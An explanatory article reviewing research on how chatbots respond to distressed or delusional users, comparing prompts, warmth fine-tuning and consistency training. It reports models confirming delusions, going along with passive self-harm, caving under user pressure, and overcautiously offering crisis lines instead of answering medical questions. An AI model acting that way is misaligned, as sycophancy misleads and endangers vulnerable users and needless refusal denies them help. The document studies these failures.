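*Lost in Delusion* tested prompts on four open-weight models that had often handled delusions badly: OLMo-3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models talked with simulated users who were distressed, some of whom were also delusional. In some versions, the model did one of four things before each reply: assess the user's distress, assess whether the user was delusional, write itself guidance on how to respond, or summarise the conversation. Other versions combined an assessment with guidance or used a fixed safety prompt.

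Asking a model to assess distress seems an obvious remedy, and the models were able to do it. In the last four turns, when users were at risk of harming themselves or others, the models recognised at least moderate distress in 88 percent or more of cases, with or without delusions. In conversations without delusions, the assessment multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36. Delusions changed that effect by a factor of 2.69, which cancels the benefit:

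0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97

In one case, a model correctly identified the user's distress and still went along with passive self-harm.

Only combining an assessment of delusion with guidance significantly reduced how much the models confirmed delusions. Guidance alone didn't make them more likely to direct users towards help, and summarising the conversation cut the odds that they would do so by 39%. A summary may repeat the user's beliefs as background facts, so developers who use summaries to shorten long emotional chats should check what those summaries present as true.

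The best method also depends on the model detecting the delusion. OLMo missed 80 percent of delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of turns in which the user was only distressed. A false alarm might lead the job-seeker's chatbot to treat ordinary despair as a psychiatric symptom.

Because the simulated users reacted to the replies, the results combine the direct effect of each prompt with its effect on the user.

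Some models hardly needed these prompts. Without them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 percent of turns. An LLM judge rated Haiku as more dismissive of users' emotions, at 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Human raters agreed only weakly on dismissiveness, so the exact gap may not mean much. But if it is roughly right, a model can reject a delusion without being as cold as Haiku was.

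### The cost of a prompt for accuracy

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy and coldness separately. In one of its examples, a user believes the Earth is flat, and friends have just humiliated them for saying so. A sycophantic model agrees with the user, while a cold one explains the physics and ignores the humiliation. A good reply would disagree about the Earth's shape and also respond to what the friends did.

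The team wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the model's replies. An LLM judge scored whether the model held to the evidence and, separately, whether it acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respected their choices. With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models failed on evidence in 26 to 64 percent of the relevant conversations. Seven of them failed on feelings and choices in no more than 5.5 percent, and Grok 4.6 did so more often.

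A prompt that put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic but worse at acknowledging feelings. The team then gave four models a balanced prompt that kept the rules about holding a position under pressure but added instructions to show proportionate warmth and pay attention to what the user had shared.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
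|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | under 2% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

For these two models, the balanced prompt reduced sycophancy about 70 to 80 percent as much as the accuracy prompt did, without making them colder. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have chosen the accuracy prompt and not noticed that it made the models colder.

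The balanced prompt had an advantage because Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it using the same rules they used to score it. Allowing warmth may not be enough to keep a model warm. In a smaller test, a prompt that asked for accuracy but explicitly permitted warmth still made two of the four models colder.

Of the sycophantic failures, 94 percent came after the first reply. This may be because users' pressure built up, but the most common failure was abandoning a position under pressure, which a model can't do until it has taken one. Five user messages are too few to show whether the balanced prompt would keep working over fifty.

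### Training models to be warmer

Instructions can lose influence as a conversation gets longer, so a developer may prefer to train the model to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that such training can make a model less willing to correct people.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes fine-tuning five models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o), which means training finished models further on new examples. The examples were replies from real chatbot conversations, rewritten in a warmer style with the aim of keeping the content the same. According to the paper's 2025 version, the training data contained 1,617 conversations.

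The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, lower than the 10 to 30 points in the article's abstract.

The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
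|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger and happiness didn't significantly change the gap, so the problem wasn't emotion in general. In the article's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat, while the original model responds that it is a sphere.

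To check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. This suggests that warmth caused the errors, although the cold replies were also more concise and may have differed in other ways.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. Training did harm even with the original replies. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 percent with either set. DeepSeek's score for honesty under pressure fell from 0.68 to 0.57 with the warm replies and to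 0.42 with the original ones.

The two control experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Ibrahim's controls used larger models, rewritten replies and about a tenth as many conversations as Shi's. The original replies in Shi's data came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and copying another model's replies can lower the quality of a model's own answers.

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues used training examples that were closer to the test questions. One version was warm throughout, while the other used a tone suited to each kind of task, such as firm replies to users who were wrong. Models trained on these examples mostly avoided the large losses in accuracy. But all three uniformly warm models scored lower for honesty under pressure, at 0.27 against 0.42 for Llama, 0.22 against 0.51 for Qwen and 0.55 against 0.62 for DeepSeek. Warmth may not explain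 all the damage in the earlier study, but training models to be warm in every reply does seem to make them less honest under pressure.

Distress can also make a model too cautious. Shi's team placed factual questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages, and accuracy on medical reasoning fell for five of the six model versions. The original Llama's accuracy dropped from 43 to 29 percent, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Similarly, a job-seeker who sounds desperate when asking for help with a cover letter might only get a helpline number.

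The link between warmth and agreement may depend on the training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. Ordinary warmth training had made models easier to talk into harmful answers. Training on the new examples made models safer while keeping them warmer than the original models. Warm replies to hostile users may train a model to be kind without giving in, but this experiment tested how models respond to harmful requests, not whether they go along with the beliefs of sad users.

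### Training for consistent answers

Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer whether or not the user reveals what they want to hear. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models. They first had each model answer a question without the user's opinion. They then added a wrong opinion to the question and trained the model to give its original answer.

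Training models to give the same answer whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion made them less sycophantic without reducing their general knowledge. A second version, which trained the model's activations to stay similar with and without the opinion, reduced sycophancy by about as much. The method uses the model's own answers as targets. Training on replies from an older, weaker model gave worse results in the same experiments.

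A developer could use the same idea for the job-seeker, training the chatbot to give the same assessment of the job market to a calm user and a despairing one. The training would need to let the sympathy vary, because a chatbot trained to give both users identical replies would learn to ignore the despair.

Models may not learn that distinction by themselves. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong hint about a multiple-choice question, but it reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. In emotional conversations, the equivalent would be a model that resists a user's hopeless conclusion but also disregards useful information, such as that the user hasn't slept for a week.

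The position of the hint mattered too. Training always placed it before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Neither study tested emotional messages, but if the same were true of them, a user who asks a question and then adds "what's the point" could still sway the model.

A developer can also train a model to take on a whole character. *Open Character Training* (2025) did this with three open-weight models and 11 personas, including a humorous one and a deeply caring one. The personas withstood adversarial prompts better than those created with system prompts or steering, and the training had little effect on the models' general abilities. But a caring character could still agree too easily, and firmer training would make that habit harder to change.

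*Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes work by Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to reward consistency over many turns and reduced inconsistency in simulated people by more than 55 percent. Training over many turns is closer to what a long conversation requires, but these models were trained to play human characters, not to steady a distressed user.

### What developers report

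OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, because parts of its safety training may degrade. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. That is encouraging, but the figure depends on which conversations OpenAI chose and how it defined a reliable reply.

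In *DelusionEval*, each additional 100 messages of history made models about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm. GPT-5.4 still discouraged harm in 63.2 percent of the relevant replies in the main test, compared with 25.0 percent in the original chats.

In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, in 27.0 percent of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has published its own tests of how Claude responds to vulnerable users. Some of them have a model continue an existing conversation, which is harder than answering a single message because the model may have to recover from earlier bad replies.

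### How much should a chatbot match its user?

All these methods aim for a steady model, but people may disagree about how steady it should be. A chatbot that uses the same calm tone for a late parcel and a death in the family could seem not to have understood. Clinicians treating people with delusions try to acknowledge the distress without endorsing the belief. *Lost in Delusion* notes that they question beliefs cautiously because a patient who feels challenged may become defensive and stop trusting them. A chatbot that always corrects the user first might lose the chance to help.

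People can like a reply that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that people trusted flattering chatbots more, even though those chatbots made them less willing to repair their conflicts with others. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot should agree with users.

These two arguments are compatible if a chatbot can acknowledge a feeling without accepting what the user concludes from it. How well models can do this is a harder question. In *Lost in Delusion*, long runs of accepting the user's premises correlated with fewer referrals to help when the user was delusional (−0.44), but with slightly more when the user was only distressed (0.26). Long runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer referrals in both cases, perhaps because a model that spends its whole reply comforting someone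 leaves no room for advice. These are only correlations, but they suggest that validation can have a downside even when the model doesn't endorse a false belief.

No single level of warmth will suit everyone. Shi and colleagues found that people gave the same reply very different scores for empathy, though they usually agreed on which of two replies was more empathetic. A developer can probably tell whether a change makes a model warmer, but will find it much harder to decide how warm the model needs to be.

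Suppose a user writes, "my mum died three weeks ago. i keep picking up my phone to ring her. i should have made her see a doctor sooner. it's my fault." Here are three possible replies:

| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Cold | "Guilt is common after a bereavement. It isn't possible to say whether an earlier appointment would have changed the outcome. Consider contacting a counsellor." |
| Steady | "I'm so sorry about your mum. It must hurt each time you reach for the phone and remember. I can't tell whether seeing a doctor sooner would have changed things, but wishing you'd pushed her doesn't make her death your fault. What would you have told her today?" |
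| Absorbed | "i can't bear it either. that phone. you should have made her go, and now it's too late. i don't think this ever stops hurting." |

The cold and steady replies are equally careful about what an earlier appointment could have changed, so a test of accuracy alone might not distinguish them. The steady reply also responds to the detail about the phone, which the cold one leaves out. The absorbed reply mentions the phone too, but it describes the grief as the model's own and treats the user's guilt as a fact.

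The steady reply matches the user in some ways. It is sadder in tone than the chatbot's usual replies, and it stays on the user's topic. It could also use short, lower-case sentences without adopting the user's conclusion. If the user next remembers a funny voicemail from their mother, the chatbot should be able to enjoy it with them. If they say they haven't eaten for days, it should talk more directly about getting help.

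The chatbot's judgement should change if the facts do, but not just because the user repeats "it's my fault" more desperately. The user might add that a doctor had urged them months ago to bring their mother in, and that they put it off. The chatbot would then have to acknowledge that the delay might have mattered, and say something kind that is still true.
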